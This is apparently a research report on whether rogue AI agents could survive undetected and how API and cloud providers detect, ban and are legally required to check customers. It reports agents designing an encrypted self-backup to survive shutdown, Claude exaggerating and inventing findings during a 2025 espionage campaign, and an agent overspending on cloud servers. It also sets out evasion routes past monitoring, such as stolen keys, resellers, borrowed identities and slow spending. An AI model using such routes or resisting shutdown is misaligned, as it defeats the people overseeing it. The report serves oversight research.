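Masumori and colleagues gave agents no assigned task, to see whether they could keep themselves going as living things do. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. The agents might have done better if they had concentrated on money. The researchers observed a few agents and kept changing the software during the run, so this was not a controlled experiment.

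In *OpenLife*, people opened accounts for the agents because many websites ask for a phone number or set puzzles meant to keep programs out. Masumori and colleagues say that an agent can't obtain an identity or a wallet by itself. This is too strong for crypto wallets, which anyone's software can create, but ordinary sign-up pages may be a bigger obstacle than AISI's simulations suggested. Because people helped, we don't know how often the agents would have failed alone.

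The agents also prepared for being shut down. They began designing a scheme that would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the other agents agreed that the original agent's host was gone. Although the scheme was unfinished, a provider that closes an agent's account would want to know about any such backup.

In a more direct test of earning, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made $0 in all four runs, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers risks from AI. The same source describes an AI that the company Andon Labs put in charge of a San Francisco shop. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

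Four days is a short time to start a business, and many people would also have made nothing. There were also few trials. Even if one agent in ten could support itself, ten independent trials would all fail about a third of the time. A population of agents might need only a few that earn well, such as the blogging agent that made about $200 in a week.

An agent with savings can also survive for a while without earning. A very active one that spends $75 a day could run for 67 days on $5,000. If an agent has been given or has stolen some money, its poor business sense therefore gives providers time to find it but isn't enough to stop it.

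### When the company is looking

The best evidence on agents facing an active search comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Hjalmar Wijk, who co-led the report, had doubted in 2024 that anyone could easily shut down every escaped model.

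METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. 80,000 Hours explains that a rogue deployment would probably not survive an active investigation, because the agents would have to keep many different records consistent with an innocent story and they still made obvious mistakes.

This is a judgment based on tests and on confidential information from the companies, not a measured survival rate. METR discloses that the companies took part voluntarily, could drop out without anyone knowing, and could remove non-public details. It stands by its conclusions, which at least do not favor the companies.

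The finding is encouraging for a company searching its own systems, since it owns the machines and can read what its agents wrote. It is harder to apply to a cloud company, which sees much less of what its customers do.

METR also expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and it tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

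## What model API providers have detected and banned

METR asked whether AI companies could find rogue agents on their own systems. A model API provider looking for rogue agents among its customers has some of the same advantages, but it has far more accounts to watch and didn't set their tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly publish reports on misuse they have stopped, which give some idea of how detection works in practice. The cases below all involve people who used AI for hacking, fraud, propaganda or risky research, or companies that wanted to copy a competitor's model. They are only indirect evidence about an agent that no one directs.

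### What a provider can see

A provider can see an agent's planning and usually the results of its actions. When an agent uses a tool, the model's reply contains the instruction to run a command or open a web page, and the next request usually contains the result. The provider also has the account's payment details and the network address and arrival time of each request.

Payment and timing can connect accounts that seem unrelated. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Speed can also reveal an agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the agents in a 2025 case sustained several operations per second, which no person could do. They also read far more text than they wrote, which suggests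 they were analyzing stolen data rather than explaining things to a user.

Providers often can't detect misuse from a single request. The spies gave Claude, Anthropic's model, tasks that looked legitimate individually. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, has similar examples. One customer was buying goods for Russia's defense industry, but each request was for something ordinary, such as a price quote. Claude also posed as human users in a network of dating apps, where no single conversation revealed the fraud. A provider therefore has to look for patterns across a whole account or several accounts, which is hard when a customer has opted out of data retention.

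Providers see little of what happens outside their own platforms. Anthropic cannot follow a propaganda campaign once the material leaves its platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some operators use different AI models at different stages of their work, so each provider may see only part of it.

### From a flag to a ban

Detection often starts with a classifier, a program that scores requests for signs of a particular kind of misuse and can block them immediately. Investigators may then examine the account that sent the requests, look for connected accounts, and ban them all.

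In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier for biological risks blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every related exchange. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the work was meant for a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told the authorities and other AI companies.

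The operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform again under new identities and had set it up to send biology requests to more permissive models. The classifier worked, but the ban did little more than briefly interrupt the operator and push some of its activity elsewhere.

Providers sometimes first learn of misuse from other organizations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam operation that OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries.

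Providers also use identity checks. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations to show a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. Anthropic can demand identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't provide it. OpenAI's approach can stop an agent before it sends any requests, while Anthropic's bothers fewer customers but only works if Anthropic notices signs of abuse.

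Either check should be a serious obstacle for an agent without human help, if AISI's 2025 test is still a guide. But Anthropic also describes a criminal group that used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and complete the identity verification, then stored the accounts for later. People can also help without knowing it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a Russian operation hired researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. An agent with some money could perhaps hire a helper with a passport in the same way.

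### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators had persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defenses. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

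Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. The closed model was a chokepoint here (case A) because the operators' software couldn't plan anything without Claude. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts or the date of the first request, so it's unclear how long detection took. It says only that the group went unnoticed long enough to launch its campaign, and that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. A slower or smaller operation might therefore have lasted longer.

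### How long other operations lasted

The later cases give a rough idea of how long misuse can continue. Those in the table all come from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Case | Scale | Known duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker attacking European political groups, spring 2026 | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | A month, on stolen API keys | Anthropic disrupted the campaign |
| Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Several large data thefts | About three weeks on one stolen key | Anthropic banned the accounts |
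| Fake dating apps, April 2026 | Over 4,700 AI personas and at least 25,000 people | At least two weeks | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Bird flu researcher in an unsupported country | Thousands of messages | Several weeks | Anthropic banned the user |
| Fake news network run by a French advertising agency | About 70 websites and 8,913 articles | Websites dated from mid-2025 | Anthropic removed the account before the sites found a real audience |

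These durations only approximate how long detection took. For example, the owner of a stolen key might have canceled it before Anthropic noticed, and the two weeks for the dating apps are only the period that Anthropic examined. Still, the durations suggest that detection often takes weeks, while an attacker can do the damage in hours. ShinyHunters affiliates needed about three hours to get from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems, so a ban after three weeks would prevent only later attacks.

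Propaganda takes longer to work, so providers have a better chance of acting in time. The French network had attracted few real readers when Anthropic closed its account, though it might never have attracted many.

OpenAI publishes less about timing. As of its 2025 report, it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month (OpenAI, 2025). *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups of accounts in detail, including the cartoons they made, but doesn't give the number of accounts or how long they had been active.

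The case most similar to a rogue agent involved Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates. They had thirteen agents that collected documents on a schedule, without human involvement in individual runs, and some of their systems kept working while they were away. If the hackers had disappeared, agents like these might have kept running until the money ran out or somebody closed the account. Anthropic stresses that people still made the decisions they cared about most, such as whom to attack.

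Google Threat Intelligence Group reports the same trend in the November 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which describes attackers as increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. Providers may find it hard to tell who is behind such a team. Anthropic used to treat a sophisticated attack as a clue that a government was involved, but no longer considers this reliable, since one person with a good model can now do what once took a group. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) similarly question whether an attacker's technical sophistication shows how dangerous they are.

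### Stolen and resold access

An API key is a secret string that identifies which account to bill, and anyone who has it can usually use the account. A rogue agent with a stolen key would not have to pass an identity check or pay for its usage, because the account's owner has already passed any check and gets the bill. At $75 a day, three weeks of inference would cost the owner about $1,600, which a large company might not notice.

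Anthropic says thieves can resell a stolen API key, run their attacks at the victim's expense, and make their activity look like the owner's. One criminal group broke into an AI vendor's testing system, took its keys for several providers, and automatically switched from its own keys to the stolen ones. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group hoped to access an unreleased Claude model but never did. In all of these cases, the thieves took the keys from customers, not from Anthropic.

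The identity company Okta studied the session tokens (which keep a user logged in) and API keys for AI services that criminals sell. Malware has often collected these from infected computers. SecurityBrief describes a case from Google in which an intruder got into a company's cloud account, turned on its AI services, and requested more graphics processors, so the victim would have been supplying both the model and the compute.

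When a provider finds a stolen key, revoking it stops the agent but may also break the innocent customer's own product until they install a new key. An identity check is little use because the real owner would pass it, though it might alert them to the theft.

Resellers cause the same problem as offshore crypto exchanges that open accounts at licensed exchanges. One reseller's account that Anthropic examined served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If one of those customers is a rogue agent, banning the reseller also cuts off the others, and the agent may only need to find another reseller.

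### Distillation and the replacement of banned accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude. It also doesn't offer Claude in China. Its attempts to stop Chinese AI companies from using Claude are the largest known test of whether bans can exclude a determined customer.

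In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, it reported further campaigns by seven companies, including the same three.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Accounts mentioned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) | More than 3,500 at the peak |
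| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) | – |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | 273 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | More than 1,500 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | – |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the two totals cover different periods. But all three companies from February still found ways to use Claude after Anthropic exposed them.

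Account networks help explain this. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool.

Each account can also look unremarkable. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. A limit on each account's use would have missed these accounts, just as Egan and Heim's threshold would miss a small agent.

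The size of such a pool equals the number of accounts opened per day times the average number of days each one lasts. To maintain 20,000 accounts, an operator must open about 670 a day if they last a month, or 2,900 a day if they last a week. If each account cost $10 to set up (an invented figure), faster bans would raise the operator's costs from $6,700 to $29,000 a day. A rogue agent that needs only one account would pay $10 a week. Quick bans and expensive sign-ups could therefore hurt companies that copy models on a large scale while barely affecting a single agent. But a single agent has no large pool to fall back on, and its one account would be much busier than most of Moonshot's.

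Anthropic has responded by trying to identify the organization behind a network before acting, so that it can ban many accounts together. It also made its models harder to copy. Zhipu gave up on Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model, because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. If a provider protects only its newest model, an agent may switch to the previous one, which could still be good enough.

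Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers without telling the customers. An agent that Anthropic had banned could therefore have moved to Moonshot and ended up using Claude again.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It also uses the cases to argue for US export controls on chips, which it has long supported. But in September 2026, three US security agencies too accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

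### Malware that needs an API key

Some malware gets instructions or code from a commercial model while it runs. Google found PROMPTFLUX, a program that depends on Google's Gemini model for its main function. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, has studied malware that contains API keys and stops working when the provider revokes them. Revoking a key disables every copy that depends on it, just as banning a shared account would disable all the agents using it.

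In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to operate a victim's phone. Its operators can replace its API keys remotely, so it can keep working if it loses one. Google disabled the assets linked to the malware and found no apps containing it on Google Play.

Replacement keys have to come from somewhere, though. PROMPTSPY depends on people who notice that a key has stopped working and supply another. An agent that no one directs would need spare keys or would have to steal or buy more. (A later section covers malware that brings its own model and needs no key.)

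### False alarms

Harm can happen within hours, so a provider might want its software to cut off suspicious accounts without waiting for a person to review them. Whether that is sensible depends heavily on how rare rogue agents are.

Suppose that a provider has 1 million accounts, 10 of which belong to rogue agents. Its monitor catches 99% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of other customers. On average, it raises 9.9 correct alarms and 0.001 × 999,990, or about 1,000, false ones. Only about 1% of the flagged accounts are rogue. In general,

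share of alarms that are correct = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of accounts that are rogue, t is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of other accounts that it wrongly flags.

| Bad accounts per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 24,000 | 23,760 | 976 | 96% |

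The last row uses the number of fraudulent accounts from Anthropic's February report, although the company's total number of accounts is certainly different from the table's. The same monitor would be nearly useless by itself against ten rogue agents, but its flags would be correct 96% of the time against a large fraud network. Success in banning such networks is therefore weak evidence about whether a provider could safely automate bans on rogue agents.

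If there were ten rogue agents, an automatic ban would cut off about 100 innocent customers for each agent it stopped. That might be worth it to stop an agent about to copy itself to thousands of machines, but hardly to stop one that writes spam. Some of those customers would be businesses whose products would stop working.

Repeated checks would raise the share of customers wrongly flagged at least once, to about 31% in a year if the monitor ran every day and made new mistakes each time. Human review would prevent most of the wrongful bans, but at 20 minutes per alarm it would require about 42 full-time reviewers. Any backlog would add to the detection lag.

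Reviewers can also struggle to recognize misuse. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A few had possible military uses, but even experts often can't tell from a conversation what a biologist intends.

A provider can reduce the harm from false alarms by choosing a milder response. Blocking one request harms an innocent customer much less than closing the account, so automating blocks makes more sense than automating bans. A provider could also require an identity check. If 95% of innocent customers completed it, about 50 of the 1,000 would lose access. Most undirected agents would probably lose access too.

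Without such a second step, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.001% for half of its alarms to be correct. Combining several signs, such as the requests, the payment details and the timing, might bring the rate closer to that, but it would help much less if the signs tend to mislead in the same cases.

### What the record leaves out

Providers can report only the operations they detect, so the number they missed is unknown. The reported durations are biased too, because they exclude operations that no one has noticed, such as one that has used a stolen key for a year. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

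Tips from outsiders could help estimate how many operations a provider misses. Suppose a provider finds 40 operations itself and outsiders independently find 10. If 8 of those 10 are among the provider's 40, it is probably catching about 80%, which suggests a total of about 50. If only one is, the total is more like 400. Both estimates would probably be too low, since everyone tends to find the most conspicuous operations. The WhatsApp and All Eyes on Wagner tips show that outsiders sometimes notice operations first, but two cases are far too few for an estimate.

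Outsiders usually can't check the providers' claims. After Anthropic's September report, The National (2026) quoted a user of X who complained that the company says things that "cannot be verified". The complaint is fair for the numbers of accounts and exchanges, which only Anthropic can count, but some of the cases have outside support. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the operation in the Central African Republic, and Microsoft had already described one of the methods that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. Anthropic also reported that the biology platform came back within days of its ban, which it is unlikely to have invented because it makes the ban look ineffective.

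### What developers must report

New state laws require developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The act covers large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

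Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Most of the cases above would probably not count as critical safety incidents. California's definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A rogue agent could meet that last condition before hurting anyone. A criminal running an agent on a stolen key for three weeks usually wouldn't meet any of the conditions.

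The laws also apply to developers and not to companies that only host other people's models. If a developer bans an agent and it moves to such a host, the host may have no duty to report it.

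## What compute providers can see, must check and have missed

Before a compute provider can cut off a rogue agent running on its machines (case B), it has to identify the agent among its customers, usually without looking at what they are doing.

### What a cloud company knows without reading anything

Cloud companies charge for each processor by the hour, so they know how many chips of which type a customer rents and for how long. They also know how the chips are connected, since customers have to ask for very fast links between them. According to Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, they also know how much data goes in and out, how many addresses it goes to, and how heavily the chips use the links between them. Some companies also record how busy each processor is and how much it uses its memory, according to Seferis and Fist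 (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*.

Two months after publishing their proposal for know-your-customer checks, Heim and Egan wrote to the US Commerce Department to argue that these signals would reliably reveal a very large training run. Their example was a run of more than 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 executive order. Finishing it in 60 days would have taken at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and renting them would have cost at least $350 million. Chips that are training a model also exchange updates at regular intervals and send little to the outside world.

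Inference leaves different traces. A popular chatbot sends a constant stream of short messages to many addresses, and its traffic may dip at night. An agent that runs its own model also does inference, but on a tiny scale.

| Signal | Very large training run | Agent running its own model | Small company running a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Tens of thousands in one cluster | About 1 to 16 | About 1 to 16 |
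| Traffic between servers | Very heavy and regular | Little or none | Little or none |
| Traffic to the outside | Little | Small, to websites and other services | Small, to customers |
| Daily pattern | Steady for weeks or months | Perhaps steady | Perhaps lower at night |
| Cost | Over $350 million in total | About $24 to $1,500 a day | About $24 to $1,500 a day |

The first column follows Heim and Egan. The other two are rough expectations, with costs based on the hardware prices given earlier.

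Working all night doesn't distinguish an agent from a company that processes documents in bulk. Traffic that goes to websites instead of customers could identify some agents, but an agent that sells something has customers too. The amount of traffic doesn't help either, because even the very active agent described earlier, at 5 million tokens a day, handles only about 20 megabytes of text, the size of a few photographs.

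In case A, a cloud company that hosts only the agent's program sees even less, just a small machine that contacts an AI company, as a great many machines now do.

### What encryption hides

Cloud companies could learn more by opening customers' files, but their own privacy protections often make this difficult. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, compares these protections at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three let customers encrypt stored data and keep the keys to themselves.

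A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, so ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while it is in use. Confidential computing protects it by doing the work inside a sealed part of the hardware that the cloud company can't look into. All three companies offer it, and Google advertises it for AI. An agent's model, instructions and memory could all sit inside such a machine.

The companies have also promised to limit their access to customers' data. Amazon says it doesn't access customers' content without their consent, except to comply with the law. Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms permit more access, since they let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. A company could ask customers what they use the machines for, but Heim and Egan point out that the answers are hard to verify.

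Despite encryption, the company can see the bill and the addresses that a machine contacts, and it can turn the machine off after a tip. Encryption therefore mainly makes it harder for the company to find an agent on its own.

### Finding jobs that a customer has split up

Seferis and Fist propose a way to catch structuring, the splitting of a large job over several accounts or cloud companies to stay below a threshold. They make five assumptions:

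- Fewer than ten cloud companies can train a frontier model.
- These companies can record the size, speed and network traffic of each job.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

The first of the method's two stages sorts individual jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist suggest a deliberately low threshold of 10^24 total operations, which is 1% of the amount that developers would have had to report under the 2023 order.

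The second stage adds up a customer's suspicious jobs that could belong together. Jobs that run one after another may be parts of a single training run. Jobs that run at the same time are counted together if they exchange a lot of data. If the total is too large or too fast, someone inspects the customer. For example, a developer might split a run of 10^26 operations into 50 jobs of 2 × 10^24. Each job is well below the reporting threshold, but the first stage flags all of them and the second adds them up to 10^26.

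A customer who disguises a training job gains little, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. Seferis and Fist identify only one case where detection fails, which is training whose separate parts hardly communicate. Researchers have cut communication about 500-fold, but only with small models on four servers.

Seferis and Fist argue case by case that the method should work, but they didn't test it on real or simulated jobs, and they note that the public data on cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. Their conclusion that detection is "likely feasible" seems fair for a few very large customers, provided that the companies share the information, which they currently do only partially.

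The method would not find agents. A server with eight H100s running at full speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. The speed threshold would have to be around 10^18 operations per second to make training take at least three years, and the same server reaches less than 1% of that. The first stage would therefore label each copy of an agent "non-training", and the second stage ignores jobs with that label. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because copies of an agent can work independently without exchanging large amounts of data.

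The method also requires companies to know which accounts belong to the same person or organization, so opening each account under a different borrowed identity would defeat it. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms because so few customers can afford frontier training, whereas a search for small agents would have to cover nearly everyone who rents a server.

The idea of judging a group of accounts together might carry over to cloud companies. Anthropic found networks of fraudulent accounts through shared payment methods and matching traffic, and a cloud company could look for similar links between small customers. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. They suggest it for near-threshold customers, but companies could also use it to compare payment details. Plenty of honest businesses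 use two clouds, though, so a match would only be a reason to look further.

Heim and Egan also wanted the government to collect totals of smaller customers' usage by region every six months. That could reveal a surge in demand from one country, but a few hundred agents would add too little to the totals to be noticed.

### Customer checks in the law

In spring 2026, cloud companies in the United States had "no binding obligation to verify their customers", according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, although two presidents had tried to create one. Companies collect names, card details and network addresses for their own purposes. Seferis and Fist write that cloud companies are already required to verify customers' identities, but this was not true in the United States.

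| Date | Measure | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Executive order by President Trump | Have the Commerce Department propose customer checks, to keep foreign hackers off US clouds | No binding rule by spring 2026 |
| October 2023 | Executive order by President Biden | Make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
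| January 2024 | Commerce Department's proposed rule | Carry out both orders | Not binding by spring 2026 |
| 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Put duties on developers of very large models and on operators of computing clusters | The governor vetoed it |
| 2026 | Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that customers use remotely | Passed the House; before the Senate in spring 2026 |
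| June 2026 | Cloud Security Act | Let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse | Introduced in Congress |
| November 2026 | Commerce Department's rule on remote access | Require an export license for chips in some data centers with large Chinese customers | In force |

The 2021 order would have been the most useful against rogue agents, because hackers, like rogue agents, are often small customers. But its checks applied to foreigners, and an agent could claim to be American. According to Lu, industry groups also told the Commerce Department in 2021 that hackers could get past the checks with false or stolen identities.

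The 2024 proposal would also have required reports on foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email, phone number and network addresses. Most of these details would also help investigators trace an agent, but running an agent on an already trained model wouldn't have triggered a report.

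SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down the machines of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a very large model. Operators would also have had to identify those customers. The shutdown requirement is close to what stopping a rogue agent would require, but it too covered only very large customers.

The main provision of the Cloud Security Act, which would let companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, has no such minimum size. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes one of the Act's sponsors, Congressman Josh Gottheimer, as saying it would give companies "the legal clarity they need". The Act would still depend on companies noticing the misuse and choosing to report it.

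The only one of these measures in force is a new rule concerning China. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power wasn't an export, so Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026).

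The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. A chip's processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is about 50 to 100 times what a frontier-capable agent needs.

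Data center operators that want chips will presumably have to ask their largest customers where they are based, but they have no new reason to ask a customer who rents one server.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses a compute threshold, but to decide which models need stricter oversight. It places duties on the developers of those models. Lu reports that Chinese policymakers have also discussed measures based on compute.

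### Can the government make cloud companies look?

Congress could require cloud companies to search their servers for dangerous AI, but the law might not survive in court. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a company that searches its own servers for its own reasons. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as a government agent and hold it to the same limits as the police. Lu argues that compulsory monitoring could turn cloud companies into government agents in this sense.

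The closest precedent concerns images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report any they discover, but doesn't require them to search. Several appeals courts have therefore held that platforms are not government agents when they search voluntarily. In one case, Facebook only had to state that it had an independent business purpose for searching. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal was safe because it likewise made companies report only what they already knew.

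A duty to search actively would be harder to defend. The big cloud companies aren't publicly known to inspect their customers' models, so they could hardly claim they would have done it anyway. Lu also gives the main reply, that the companies' terms of service already prohibit many harmful uses and they have an interest in enforcing them. This reply seems fairly strong for rogue agents, because a company has obvious business reasons not to host one.

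The Fourth Amendment also protects only information that people can reasonably expect to stay private. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the phone numbers a person dials don't qualify, because the phone company records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat processor hours and payment records the same way. Lu thinks encrypted files are more like the contents of a locked briefcase and deserve protection.

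The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting data is like writing in code or a foreign language, which has never created a right to privacy. Lu's side replies that encryption is different because nobody can guess a modern key, while anyone can learn a language. The Supreme Court has become more protective of digital data since 2001, particularly on phones. No court has settled the question for the cloud, and courts disagree about whether customers give up their rights by accepting terms of service that hardly anyone reads.

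Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether police go beyond a company's own search when they open a file that its software flagged but no employee has viewed. Two have held that they do, and two have held that they don't. A cloud company that used software to spot agents might therefore want a person to review each case before passing on any data, which would increase the detection lag.

Lu's other argument is about free speech. The government can probably make companies report plain facts, such as how much computing a customer used. Making them give an opinion on whether a model could be used maliciously is harder to justify. Deciding whether a customer is a rogue agent calls for the same kind of opinion. Forcing a company to write software that defeats its own encryption might also count as compelled speech. Apple raised this objection in 2016, when the FBI wanted help with a locked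 iPhone, but the FBI got in another way and the court never decided. Critics reply that such software is purely functional and expresses nothing.

These limits probably matter more for prosecuting an agent's owner than for stopping the agent, because courts usually remedy an unlawful search by excluding the evidence from trial, and an undirected agent won't be tried. But customers or cloud companies could also ask a court to block the law altogether. Lu recommends that any rule cover only usage figures and payment records, and concedes that regulators would learn less that way. Usage figures reveal almost nothing about small agents, so regulators would have to rely mostly on payment records for those.

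### Cases that cloud companies missed

Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services. Reuters journalists discovered this by searching Chinese procurement documents, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

This was a failure of the rules at least as much as of detection. US policy at the time didn't treat renting the chips as an export, so AWS had little legal reason to check, and it may have known who its customer was. The case is therefore poor evidence on whether a cloud company could find a customer it was looking for.

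A case from May 2026 is closer to the problem of rogue agents. An agent asked to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practice running internet infrastructure. The agent's operator wanted an index of the network and had given the agent access to an AWS account. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account from the network's side. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

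InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) explains how the bill got so large. The agent chose to rent five powerful servers, each with 48 virtual processors, along with supporting services. It then repeated the setup several times, renting duplicates of everything. By community estimates, a server costing $5 a month would have been enough. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

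The operator noticed because of the charge to a payment card. AWS's budget alerts rely on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, so they arrive after the money is spent. A separate AWS log records each new server within minutes, but customers have to set up their own alerts for it. Nobody was watching that log, which would have revealed the agent almost immediately.

InfoQ describes a second case, in which attackers stole access keys from a three-person agency and spent $14,000 in one day on Claude through AWS's Bedrock service. That was about a thousand times the agency's usual monthly AWS bill of $10 to $15. Again, the agency learned of the problem from its card. Comparing each customer's spending with its own past spending would have exposed the problem quickly, without anyone reading the customer's data.

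Both cases became public because the customers or people around them talked. If AWS had stopped a hundred similar incidents within minutes, few outsiders would have heard of them, so the two cases can't be used to estimate how often AWS fails. They do show that a customer can behave very oddly for a day without being cut off. A rogue agent trying to keep running would be harder to spot, because it has good reason to spend slowly and a new account has no past activity for comparison.

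### How concentrated the market is

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and plausibly fewer than ten companies can train a frontier model. Large data centers are more numerous. Heim and Egan cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Most belonged to leading US technology companies, and only a minority contained AI chips.

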